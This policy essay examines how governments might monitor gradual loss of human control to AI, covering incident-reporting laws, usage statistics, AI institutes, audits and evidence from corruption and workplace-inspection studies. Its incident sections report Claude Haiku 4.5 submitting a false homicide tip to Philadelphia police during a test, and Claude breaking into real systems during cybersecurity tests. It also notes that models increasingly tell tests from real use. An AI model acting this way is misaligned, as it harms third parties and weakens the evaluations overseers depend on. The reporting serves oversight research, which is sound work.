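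LawAI proposes replacing the tests of harm with a list of observable events. A company would have to report whenever a model got around its controls, carried out a cyberattack by itself or disrupted critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was hurt. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's models, including small and unreleased ones. It would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, and it would spare companies from estimating catastrophic risk to decide whether to file, but the list would still include only sudden events.

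### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invented and performed example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, claiming that it might have seen someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

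The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in their own records. They called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

Most of that delay came before any reporting deadline could have started. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28 and notified the police on October 7. Detection took 72 days, and notification took another nine. SB 53 did not require a report, since nobody was hurt, but if it had, Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the notification forward by only about six days. To shorten the time before detection, a law would have to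 require companies to search their own records. LawAI recommends a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, partly so that companies don't benefit from failing to look.

Even a company that searches its own records can miss a serious incident. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a fourth case, from January. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

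No victim or inspector could search on that scale, which is a good argument for relying on companies' reports. But the company found the fourth case seven months late, while doing work for an outside evaluator. So outside scrutiny can improve a company's own detection even before the outsiders read anything.

The tip also shows how a public body can receive information without learning from it. For 81 days the Philadelphia police held direct evidence of an AI system misbehaving, and nobody there knew, because a spam filter, working as intended, had caught the message. A human victim of the same mistake might have complained, but this incident involved only a model and a web form.

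Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others that involved federal, state and local websites. The company notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged the real-world effects to be minimal. US law did not require this much disclosure, and Anthropic chose what to include and how severe to call it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI considers voluntary reports from AI companies insufficient and wants mandatory ones, backed by a power to investigate.

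### What companies publish about usage

Incident reports record departures from normal operation, but a gradual loss of control would change what counts as normal operation. A government looking for one would therefore learn more from regular figures on who uses AI, for which decisions, and with how much human involvement. Most existing figures are disclosed voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures of how far AI has taken over their own research, and both analyse how customers use their products.

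Anthropic's Economic Index, published every few months since early 2025, sorts conversations by whether the user hands over a task to Claude or works on it with Claude. From early 2025 to August, the share in which users gave an instruction and took the result rose from 27% to 39%, and handing over became more common than working together. By November, working together was ahead again, at 52% to 45%. Anthropic thought new product features might explain part of the reversal. A government with only the August figures might have announced a trend that had reversed by November. With a longer series, it could have seen how much the figures normally fluctuate.

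OpenAI and several outside economists published a similar analysis of ChatGPT in September 2025. They found that the share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53% to 73% in a year, which is useful for understanding how AI fits into private life. But the analysis covered consumer accounts and left out the business products that a bank or a ministry would buy. A loss of human influence over institutions would be most likely to show in the use of those products.

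Voluntary figures also cannot be added together, because each company uses its own categories and a person who uses three assistants appears in three datasets. A company can change a definition or stop publishing when the numbers become awkward. A law could standardize the categories and set a publication schedule, but no jurisdiction has yet placed AI companies under a general duty to report how far their customers have delegated decisions.

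Governments have done more to report their own use of AI. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, with more than 1,700 entries in 2024. California requires its Department of Technology to keep an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in state agencies. In 2025 the news site CalMatters reported that, in the first inventory, none of the nearly 200 state bodies the department asked said that it used such a system. Yet California's prisons were using software that scores how likely inmates are to reoffend. Agencies apparently reported no such systems because officials read "high-risk" narrowly, or thought that a system that only advises a human does not count.

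### New York's automation box

Some legislators have tried to measure the change through lost jobs. Large employers in New York must warn the state before mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" is a reason. An employer who ticks it must name the technology, such as AI or robots.

By early 2026, about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices since the box appeared, and none had ticked it, according to Bloomberg. Amazon's chief executive had told staff in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years.

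The companies may have answered truthfully, and cut jobs to save money or undo earlier overhiring, with AI playing no part. But if automation was a reason for just one in 50 of them, and all of them answered truthfully, the chance of getting 160 blank boxes would be about 4%. Either automation was a very rare cause of mass layoffs in New York, or some companies that should have ticked the box didn't. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, counted about 55,000 US cuts in 2025 for which employers cited AI. Some of those employers may have blamed AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales. Companies seem to give different reasons to different audiences, and neither count reliably measures AI's effect on jobs.

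The form asks about the cause of the layoffs, so a company that gives its staff AI tools, finds that each person does more, and then cuts 500 jobs "to improve efficiency" can leave the box blank without lying outright. Companies would find it harder to avoid factual questions, such as how many people did a task last year, how many do it now, and whether an AI system does part of it. The notices also cover only mass layoffs, so a company that stops replacing people who leave can hand the same amount of work to AI without filing one.

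The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed in November 2025, would address part of this. Large companies and federal agencies would report quarterly to the Department of Labor on layoffs, hiring, retraining and unfilled positions due to AI, and the department would publish the totals. Congress has not passed the bill. It still depends on employers to say which changes AI caused, so they might again leave the answer blank, but counting unfilled positions would at least help detect jobs that disappear gradually as employers stop filling vacancies.

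Even accurate job figures would only indirectly show whether people are losing control to AI. A court could keep all its clerks and judges while they approved whatever a model drafted, and a factory could replace half its workers with machines that its managers fully understand and direct.

### Near misses and totals

Critics of relying on incident reports can argue that the number of reports might stay flat or fall even as people gradually lost control to AI. Suppose that AI agents make a million important decisions in a state in one year, and that one in 10,000 leads to a reportable incident. The state receives 100 reports. Four years later, the agents make four million such decisions, but they have improved, and only one in 40,000 leads to an incident. The state again receives 100 reports, although people have handed over four times as many decisions. If the agents had improved a little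 faster, the count would have fallen, which would have suggested that AI was becoming less of a concern.

Applying a reporting threshold to each incident separately makes a gradual loss of control even harder to detect, because a thousand small handovers to AI that harm nobody produce no reports, no matter how much human influence they remove in total.

The usual reply draws on aviation, where crashes are too rare to reveal much about trends but near misses are common. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which US pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses and mistakes, and the aviation regulator waives some penalties for those who do. The same reasoning applies to AI. If two serious incidents happen in an ordinary year, a 30% increase in the underlying risk will usually be invisible, because two, three or four incidents could all be chance. If there are also 200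 near misses in an ordinary year, a 30% increase brings the number to about 260. Chance usually moves a count of 200 by about 14 in either direction, so a rise of 60 would stand out.

LawAI wants California to require developers to report near misses and anything else they believe is important for public safety, public health or national security. It also wants regular reports on risks from automated AI research to replace the current internal-use summaries. These reports would be due even in quarters without incidents, and could show a trend. In Europe, it argues that reports should cover any material increase in the dangers listed in the Code of Practice, which include loss of control and harmful manipulation. But a duty that depends on what a company believes is hard to enforce, and companies that worry less about their models would be required to report less.

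Near-miss counts are also easy to misread. They rise when AI systems become more dangerous, but also when staff report near misses more conscientiously. NASA warns users that its own database cannot show how common a problem is. Usage figures would remove some of this uncertainty. In the example with 100 reports a year, a regulator who knew that decisions had risen from one million to four million would see both that the agents had become more reliable and that people depended on them far more. More reports also mean more work for the companies that write them and the officials who read them.

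The larger difficulty is deciding what would count as a near miss for human control. It could be an official trying to overrule an AI system and finding no way to do it, or an outage during which an office cannot do its job. Suppose each of a welfare ministry's 40 local offices loses its AI system for one afternoon a year. If three offices have to stop processing claims in the first year, the ministry is coping, but if 15 have to stop three years later, the offices are losing the ability to work without AI. Each such outage is easy to define, date and record, and the yearly total would measure a slow change. Counting these outages would also cost less than running planned drills, since outages happen anyway.

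None of the current laws would require anyone to report this information. SB 53 covers only incidents that involve injury, catastrophic damage or deception by a model. The EU definition covers disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is irreversible, which excludes an outage that is fixed the same day. Nearly all the duties also fall on the companies that develop AI. OpenAI may know how much computing a ministry buys from it, but it doesn't know whether the ministry's staff could decide a claim without using its models. A reporting duty aimed at gradual loss of control would have to apply to the organisations that use AI, including the government's own departments.

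## Government AI institutes and the limits of state capacity

If the law required ministries and companies to report how well they could manage without AI, someone would have to check the reports. An inspector who tested a benefits office by planting 50 errors in its caseload would need a legal right to enter the office and use its systems, enough skill to write realistic errors, a sound way of choosing that office from thousands of others, and the power to make the office change if its staff missed most of the errors. Governments have set up several public bodies to study advanced AI since 2023. These bodies have some of the skill, and one has gained legal powers, but they mainly test AI models rather than visit the offices that use them.

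### Three institutes

| | UK AI Security Institute | US center (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | About €46.5 million in initial funding |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Small, with no permanent head | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff |
| Access to AI models | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies | A legal right, since August 2026 |
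| What it chooses to examine | Mainly new frontier models | Mainly new frontier models | Models that may break the rules or pose a systemic risk |
| Power to act on findings | None of its own | None of its own | Fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |

The British institute has the most technical skill of the three. It tests new models, often before their release, and tells the developer about the weaknesses it finds. This work depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, because British law gives the institute no right to demand access to a model or block its release.

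The American center has had a bad year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. In April the government hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of the center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became acting director. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress started asking why. Unpublished findings may still help officials, but legislators and the public cannot use them or tell whether the center is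 doing its job.

Of the government AI institutes, only the European Commission's AI Office has legal powers over AI companies. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce its demands for documents from companies that provide general-purpose models. If the documents don't settle whether a company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through the company's ordinary interface or by examining the source code. It can appoint outside experts to help. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access risks the same fines as one that breaks the rules.

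This comes close to police-patrol oversight, although the Commission needs a reason to evaluate a model and cannot pick one at random. A panel of independent scientists can supply that reason by sending the Commission a "qualified alert" about the model. The alert works like a fire alarm that experts can pull, which suits dangers the public would not notice.

The larger gap is that these powers cover the companies that provide models but not the ministries that use them. National authorities will supervise AI in benefits offices and courts once the high-risk rules apply, but many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming those authorities.

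### Models more than institutions

The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives a fair picture of what these bodies study. Most of it covers what models can do in biology, chemistry and hacking, how easily people can get around their safeguards, and whether models might escape control. A shorter part covers society. Researchers asked people in Britain whether they used AI for emotional support, ran experiments on political persuasion, and tracked new tools that let AI agents carry out financial transactions. The work on financial tools is the closest any of the three institutes has come to an indicator of delegation. It would be much more useful for detecting a gradual loss of control if the institute repeated it every year and extended it to public services.

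In September 2025, the American center's best-known evaluation compared the performance, cost, security and political slant of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with those of American models. The EU's Code of Practice lists four risks for companies to assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In the Code, "loss of control" means a model that escapes or resists oversight, so the term would not cover a court whose judges sign whatever a well-behaved model drafts.

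International research has a similar balance. The UK institute provides part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote independently of any government. The report's chapter on risks is about 50 pages long. Seven of those pages cover human autonomy, and they are mostly about individuals' skills and habits.

There are good reasons for this emphasis. A model that helps someone make a pathogen could lead to thousands of deaths within months, and a small team can test for that ability from its offices. The team would have to spend weeks in a planning department to find out whether the department still makes its own decisions. Testing models is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a test before release can miss a dangerous ability.

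National auditors, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) and Britain's National Audit Office, already have the right to visit government departments and can demand records from most of them, and the GAO has more than 3,000 staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a draft report for a federal advisory agency, cites a GAO survey that found over 1,200 current and planned uses of AI in government. A government that wanted to inspect its own departments could start by lending staff between the auditors, which have access, and the AI institutes, which have the technical knowledge. This would probably be faster than founding a new inspectorate, but it would not cover private companies.

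### California's private auditors

California has tried to make up for the shortage of public inspectors by using private ones. If private firms carry out 400 audits a year and the state repeats 20 of them to check the firms' work, the state does only a twentieth of the audits it would otherwise have to do. It still needs people skilled enough to repeat an audit, but far fewer of them.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws of this kind in 2026. One, Senate Bill 813, creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analyses the bill as it stood in July, describes two levels of standard. An AI system must comply with state law to meet the minimum standard and do substantially better than the law requires to meet the advanced one. A seven-member commission would write both standards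 and review them at least once a year. Its members would include two people from AI businesses, an academic, representatives of workers and civil society, the attorney general and the president of the state's accountancy board. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and on what they must report. Anyone who audits AI systems will have to register starting in 2029.

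Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires AI companies to be audited. The benefit of volunteering for an audit under SB 813 is that a court hearing a later lawsuit over harm from the company's AI may take the audit into account, though the audit doesn't settle the matter. The incentive to accept proactive monitoring therefore comes from the fear of being sued, and a lawsuit is a form of complaint that a gradual loss of control would seldom prompt.

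A related weakness of the standards is that nothing obliges the commission to write a test of whether staff can still overrule a system or work without it. In the July version, the advanced standard covers safety, efficacy, reliability, security and robustness. A system that did well on all of these is the kind an office would hand more and more decisions to. The commission would also have to consider a system's foreseeable risks and the people it affects, which leaves room for such a test.

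In November 2026 the state published recommendations that go much further. According to the Governor of California, the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage, from training to use. It should also be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027. But California's laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so a law passed in 2027 would start in 2028 unless a two-thirds vote made it take effect sooner.

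### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An outside auditor sees what the company hands over. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies instead, with roughly the same access as employees. Bank supervisors have long done something similar by stationing examiners at the largest banks.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for federal legislation and calls them an early outline. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

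1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, or even internal use, through a defined procedure.
3. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company and examine its safety practices and controls.
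4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build the next one.
5. Legislation would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, which is some evidence that the method is practical, but Anthropic could stop at any time. Amodei sees the same problem across the industry, arguing that the public would be at risk if even one company defected. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

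A small number of embedded evaluators could see a lot. Thirty people, five at each of six companies, could read internal messages and watch staff make decisions. They could find out how much of a company's research AI was directing, and whether anyone there still understood it. They would learn much less about the company's customers. The mandatory tests in Amodei's outline also concentrate on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks, so the plan would put the inspectors with the best access where AI is made and leave others to monitor the courts, banks and ministries that use it.

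| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to accept inspection |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | Companies that provide the models |
| California, SB 813 | Law; criteria for approving auditors due by May 2027 | Nobody |
| California, AB 1405 | Law; registry starts in 2029 | Nobody, but auditors must register |
| California's November recommendations | Proposal | AI companies |
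| Amodei's five principles | Proposal | Frontier developers |

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics of proactive monitoring doubt that governments can hire the specialists to do it. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, and the ordinary US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. AI companies have advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, excluding shares. Some specialists will accept less money for public service, which has helped the British institute recruit well. But if each specialist costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the American center's $10 million would cover 33 of them and leave nothing for computing. Many who join will later leave for the companies they inspected.

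The pay gap matters less for inspecting offices than for testing models. Someone who plants errors in benefit claims has to know benefits law thoroughly and AI reasonably well. A government can find such a person among its senior caseworkers, though it will need to do so while it still employs them.

Access is a more serious problem in Britain and the United States. An inspectorate that relies on invitations can examine only the companies that invite it. In September 2026 six US companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and according to ABC News the administration has not explained how it will monitor what the companies do. The administration has said it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White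 House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A legislature could fix the access problem by passing a law, as the EU did.

Laws take time. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. California's registry, for example, opens in 2029, about three years after the governor signed the law. In the earlier worked example of a department losing its experienced staff, the whole reform took that long. Slow rules do less damage if they are based on things that stay the same, such as whether an office can work for a week without AI, than if they name a type of model or an amount of computing power.

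Statistical offices could track a slow change across the whole economy and already have legal authority to run surveys, but many are short of money or of people willing to answer. In 2023 Britain's Office for National Statistics suspended estimates from its main employment survey because only about 17% of the households it approached were responding. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting prices in three cities for lack of resources. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives the Census Bureau substantial extra money, but for the 2030 census, which the Constitution requires. A new survey on delegation to AI would have to compete with such work for funding. Adding three or four questions to the Bureau's existing business survey would cost far less, and the main drawbacks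 would be a longer form and perhaps fewer replies.

The sceptics' strongest argument concerns legislators. McCubbins and Schwartz explained in 1984 why members of Congress gain little from patrols, and the American center's budget fits their account. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to write the center into law but put off the question of paying for it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year, though a separate vote would have to provide the money. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the right figure was. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire.

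This could change. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told *Newsweek* that voters in the November 2026 midterm elections had shown they were unhappy about AI, and she expected the new Democratic majorities to regulate more actively. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs, expected President Trump to veto anything they passed. But public anger mostly follows visible harms, so a Congress that responds to it may pay for inspectors to look for rogue agents and unsafe chatbots, but probably not for a yearly check on whether the Department of Agriculture can still process a claim by hand.

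### How far a small sample goes

Supporters of patrols reply that inspectors don't need to look at everything. If every office has some chance of a visit, and a bad result has serious enough consequences, offices will behave as though the inspectors were coming. As a rough estimate, 30 inspectors working in teams of four, with each inspection taking three weeks, could complete 110 inspections in a year of 44 working weeks. US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, so the inspectors could examine about one in 15 each year.

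Whether this deters anyone depends on the penalty. If *p* is the chance of an inspection, *d* the chance that the inspector recognises a violation, and *F* the fine, a company that weighs only money will comply when

*p* × *d* × *F* > *G*

where *G* is what it gains by not complying. Suppose a company saves $1 million a year by letting its human review become a formality, the chance of inspection is one in 15, and inspectors recognise the problem half the time. The fine then has to exceed $30 million. At the same odds, a fine of $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for a violation, is worth about $33,000 to avoid. A fine of 3% of turnover for a company with revenue of $50 billion is worth $50 million to avoid. Europe's penalties are therefore large enough to make a small sample work, and California's are not, unless bad publicity does most of the punishing.

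Inspections also need a specific rule to enforce. Deterrence affects what people choose to do, but an office can lose its skills gradually without anyone choosing it. A law could, for example, require each benefits office to keep enough trained staff to decide a tenth of its claims without AI. An inspector could test this in a day, and a manager who neglected the requirement would know that an inspection might reveal it.

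Fining public offices makes little sense, since one part of the government would be paying another. Publishing the results, requiring a plan for improvement or halting further automation would probably have more effect. The inspectors would also need a complete list of offices and systems to draw from. California's first inventory, in which no state body reported using a high-risk system, would have been useless for this, because an office that leaves itself off the list cannot be selected for inspection.

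A small sample is worse at measuring trends than at deterring violations. Suppose inspectors find that staff could do without the AI system for a week in 60% of the cases they visit. With 110 random visits, the true figure for all 1,700 systems could easily be nine percentage points higher or lower. If the figure fell by six points a year, inspectors would need about three years of results to be confident that the decline was real. Returning to some of the same offices each year would shorten this, since differences between offices would matter less. Sending every office a short questionnaire and having inspectors check a sample of the answers would also help.

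### Inspectors who use AI

Regulators can also manage with fewer staff by using AI themselves. Karanicolas describes several examples from the US government. The Securities and Exchange Commission uses one tool to find suspicious company filings and another to detect insider trading by comparing traders who made money with traders who lost it. The Environmental Protection Agency worked with the University of Chicago on a system to choose which hazardous waste sites to inspect, and detected 47% more violations with it. At that rate, the agency could find as many violations as before with about a third fewer inspections.

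That system could learn from years of records about which sites had broken the law. Nobody has similar records of offices that lost control of their decisions, so a model would have little to learn from until inspectors had made several hundred visits without its help. Even then, it would be best at finding more of what they had already found. A similar problem affected COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict which defendants will reoffend. Its maker compared overall accuracy, which was about the same for Black and white defendants, but missed that the program's mistakes tended to overstate the risk posed by Black defendants and understate the risk posed by white defendants. Journalists discovered this in 2016.

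AI would be more useful at first for dull work. It could read thousands of government contracts and invoices to find AI systems, such as the software that scored California's prisoners, that are missing from an official inventory. It could write realistic false claims for inspectors to plant. It could also rerun past cases with the caseworker's recommendation reversed. Human inspectors can fairly easily check a sample of the AI's work on each of these tasks.

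Karanicolas warns that automated enforcement can damage the public's trust, which agencies need because they rely on most people to obey most rules without being forced to. In Arkansas and Idaho, automated decisions drastically cut home care for disabled people, and officials ignored early complaints until lawyers took the programmes to court. Karanicolas therefore wants agencies to consider what they may be giving up as they rely more on AI, and to be willing to retire a tool. An inspectorate that tests for dependence on AI would need to run the same tests on itself.

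It should also keep some visits random, however good the software becomes. Visits that a model selects will find more problems per trip, but they cannot show how common the problems are, because the model selects the places it rates as worst. If the model selected 80 of the 110 visits and 30 were random, the random ones would give only a rough estimate of the overall rate, but they could reveal kinds of failure that the model was never trained to detect.

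## What proactive monitoring achieves and what it costs

Random visits would show a government how common a problem is, but they might not reduce it. No government has yet proactively monitored for a gradual loss of control to AI, so the evidence comes from fields where governments have long looked for stolen money, unpaid wages, unsafe workplaces, dirty air and dangerous drugs. In some of these fields, researchers have compared inspections with complaints, or places that were inspected with places that were not.

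### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes a randomised experiment in 608 villages on Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road, typically with about $8,800 of public money. Local officials could steal some of the money by billing for rock that never arrived, or for work that villagers had done unpaid.

Before building began, Olken told a random set of villages that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their road and read out its findings at a public meeting. The chance of an audit stayed at about 4% in the other villages. In a separate random draw, Olken also chose villages whose residents would get help monitoring the project. In each of these villages, the researchers sent 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings at which officials account for the money, because few villagers would attend uninvited. In some villages, the invitation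 came with an anonymous comment form.

To measure theft, engineers dug into each finished road to see how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, checked local prices, and asked workers what they had earned. They also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost in construction without any theft. Any spending a village claimed beyond the engineers' estimate counted as missing.

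Making audits certain cut the missing share of spending from 27.7% to 19.2%. Olken put the effect at about eight percentage points, although one version of the analysis gave 4.8 points, which could be chance. The invitations raised attendance by about 40% but reduced missing spending by only two or three points, which could also be chance.

That average covers two kinds of theft. In villages that received only invitations, missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials did not fall at all. Olken's explanation is that labourers came to the meetings to defend their own pay, whereas thin gravel hurt everyone a little. Villagers seemed to know more about the missing materials than about the missing wages, so ignorance probably does not explain the difference. This is an example of Olson's collective action problem, and a gradual loss of influence to AI is more like the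 missing gravel than the missing wages because it also harms each person only a little.

The comment forms that schools handed out reduced missing spending by five to nine percentage points, though not every version of the estimate was statistically significant. Forms handed out by neighbourhood heads had no effect and contained more favourable ratings, presumably because the heads had chosen friendly recipients.

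Audits had weaknesses too. The auditors found fault in 90% of the villages they visited, but mostly with paperwork, and they rarely had enough evidence to prosecute anyone. Officials who expected an audit gave more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. Villages that had already had one audit during construction did no better than villages still waiting for theirs, so the threat of an audit seems to have produced most of the effect. An audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken warned that officials might learn to bribe the auditors over time. A later trial in the Indian state of Gujarat addressed this danger.

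Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the same data in *Monitoring Corruption* and reached a conclusion more favourable to monitoring by citizens. The table gives the average share of spending that went missing. The second row combines villages that received invitations alone with those that also received comment forms.

| | Audit unlikely | Audit certain |
|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
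| Invitations through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

Auditing and citizen monitoring each reduced missing spending by roughly a third, and combining them reduced it no further. Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that citizen monitoring alone was almost three times as cost-effective as auditing. They also found that people in audited villages were less likely to attend the meetings, speak at them or raise problems, perhaps because they thought the auditors would deal with everything.

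This working paper splits an already modest sample into smaller groups, so chance could explain more of the pattern than in the original experiment. But if the pattern is real, starting patrols might reduce the number of complaints a government receives, so it would need to keep telling people that their complaints still matter.

### Workers who do not complain

Unlike the Indonesian villagers, who had a meeting to go to, an American worker whose employer withholds overtime pay has to approach the government alone. *Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement* (Weil, 2010) reports that complaints prompted 76% of the federal wage agency's investigations in 2008. Weil and Amanda Pyles had earlier estimated, conservatively, that there were about 130 overtime violations for every complaint, with very large differences between industries.

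A low complaint rate is a bigger problem if the complaints don't come from the places with the worst conditions. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, which covers both wages and workplace safety, concludes that conditions explain only a relatively small part of the differences in complaints between industries. Equitable Growth's *Strategic enforcement and co-enforcement of U.S. labor standards are needed* estimates that private households in San Francisco, which employ cleaners and carers, had more than 1,300 minimum-wage violations per complaint. Grittner and Johnson (2020) explain that such gaps do the most damage when the things that keep workers quiet, such as fear of retaliation, are most common where conditions are worst, because inspectors who follow complaints then go to the wrong places.

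In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed retail and food workers and found that 38% had experienced a violation. Of those, 26.5% complained, mostly to their own managers, and only 1.4% reported it to a state or federal agency.

If workers report 1.4% of violations, inspectors who checked one case in 50 at random would find more. But a single complaint can expose a whole workplace. If 50 people at a warehouse are underpaid and each has a 1.4% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 51%. For a household with five underpaid staff, it is about 7%. Complaints may therefore work fairly well for large employers and badly for small ones, even if every worker is equally willing to complain.

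Weil's remedy is to use complaints more selectively. He sorts industries by how common violations and complaints are, and recommends thorough investigations where violations are common but complaints are rare. This requires an estimate of violations that doesn't depend on complaints, which household surveys can provide for wages. Nobody has an equivalent estimate of lost human influence, so a government could not yet identify which ministries with few complaints most need investigation.

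Inspectors also need complainants. Equitable Growth notes that a complaint gives an inspector a cooperating witness, who may know how the employer hides violations. Without one, an inspector facing falsified timesheets may be unable to prove anything. Complaints can also become more common. Weil and colleagues associate union membership with an eightfold increase in reports to government. But agencies need staff to read them. The Government Accountability Office's *Fair Labor Standards Act* (2020) reports that the number of federal wage investigators fell by 25% between 2010 and 2019, and that their agency kept up partly by not investigating low-priority complaints.

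### Safety inspections and jobs

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which provided a good test of the effects of inspections. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 18%, and cut the cost of injuries by 26%. The study found no detectable job loss, though employers often object that inspections destroy jobs.

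In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported slightly better estimates for employment, payroll and sales at the inspected firms, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The sales estimate was the least certain, with a range from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so the study cannot rule out a moderate loss of sales. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others.

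Levine and his co-authors counted insurance claims rather than the injuries recorded in employers' own logs. Inspectors often tell employers to keep better logs, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit that made the workplace safer. Inspecting AI companies could likewise increase the number of reported incidents at first, and a government that judged its inspectors by that number would mistakenly think they had failed.

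The study is weaker than its title suggests. The agency chose firms to inspect at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from and had to find comparison firms themselves. A US Department of Labor review therefore rates the evidence as moderate. The sample also included only single-site firms with at least ten employees, and the study could not show whether the threat of inspection made uninspected firms safer.

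The same researchers studied a larger federal trial with a true control group. It covered 13,251 of the country's most hazardous workplaces, some of which the federal safety agency had picked for inspection by lottery. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4% over roughly four years, or 0.8 injuries per workplace. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and there was again no detected effect on business. In a later analysis, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) put the reduction at 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over five years. Part of the difference probably comes from how each estimate treats comparison workplaces that the agency later inspected.

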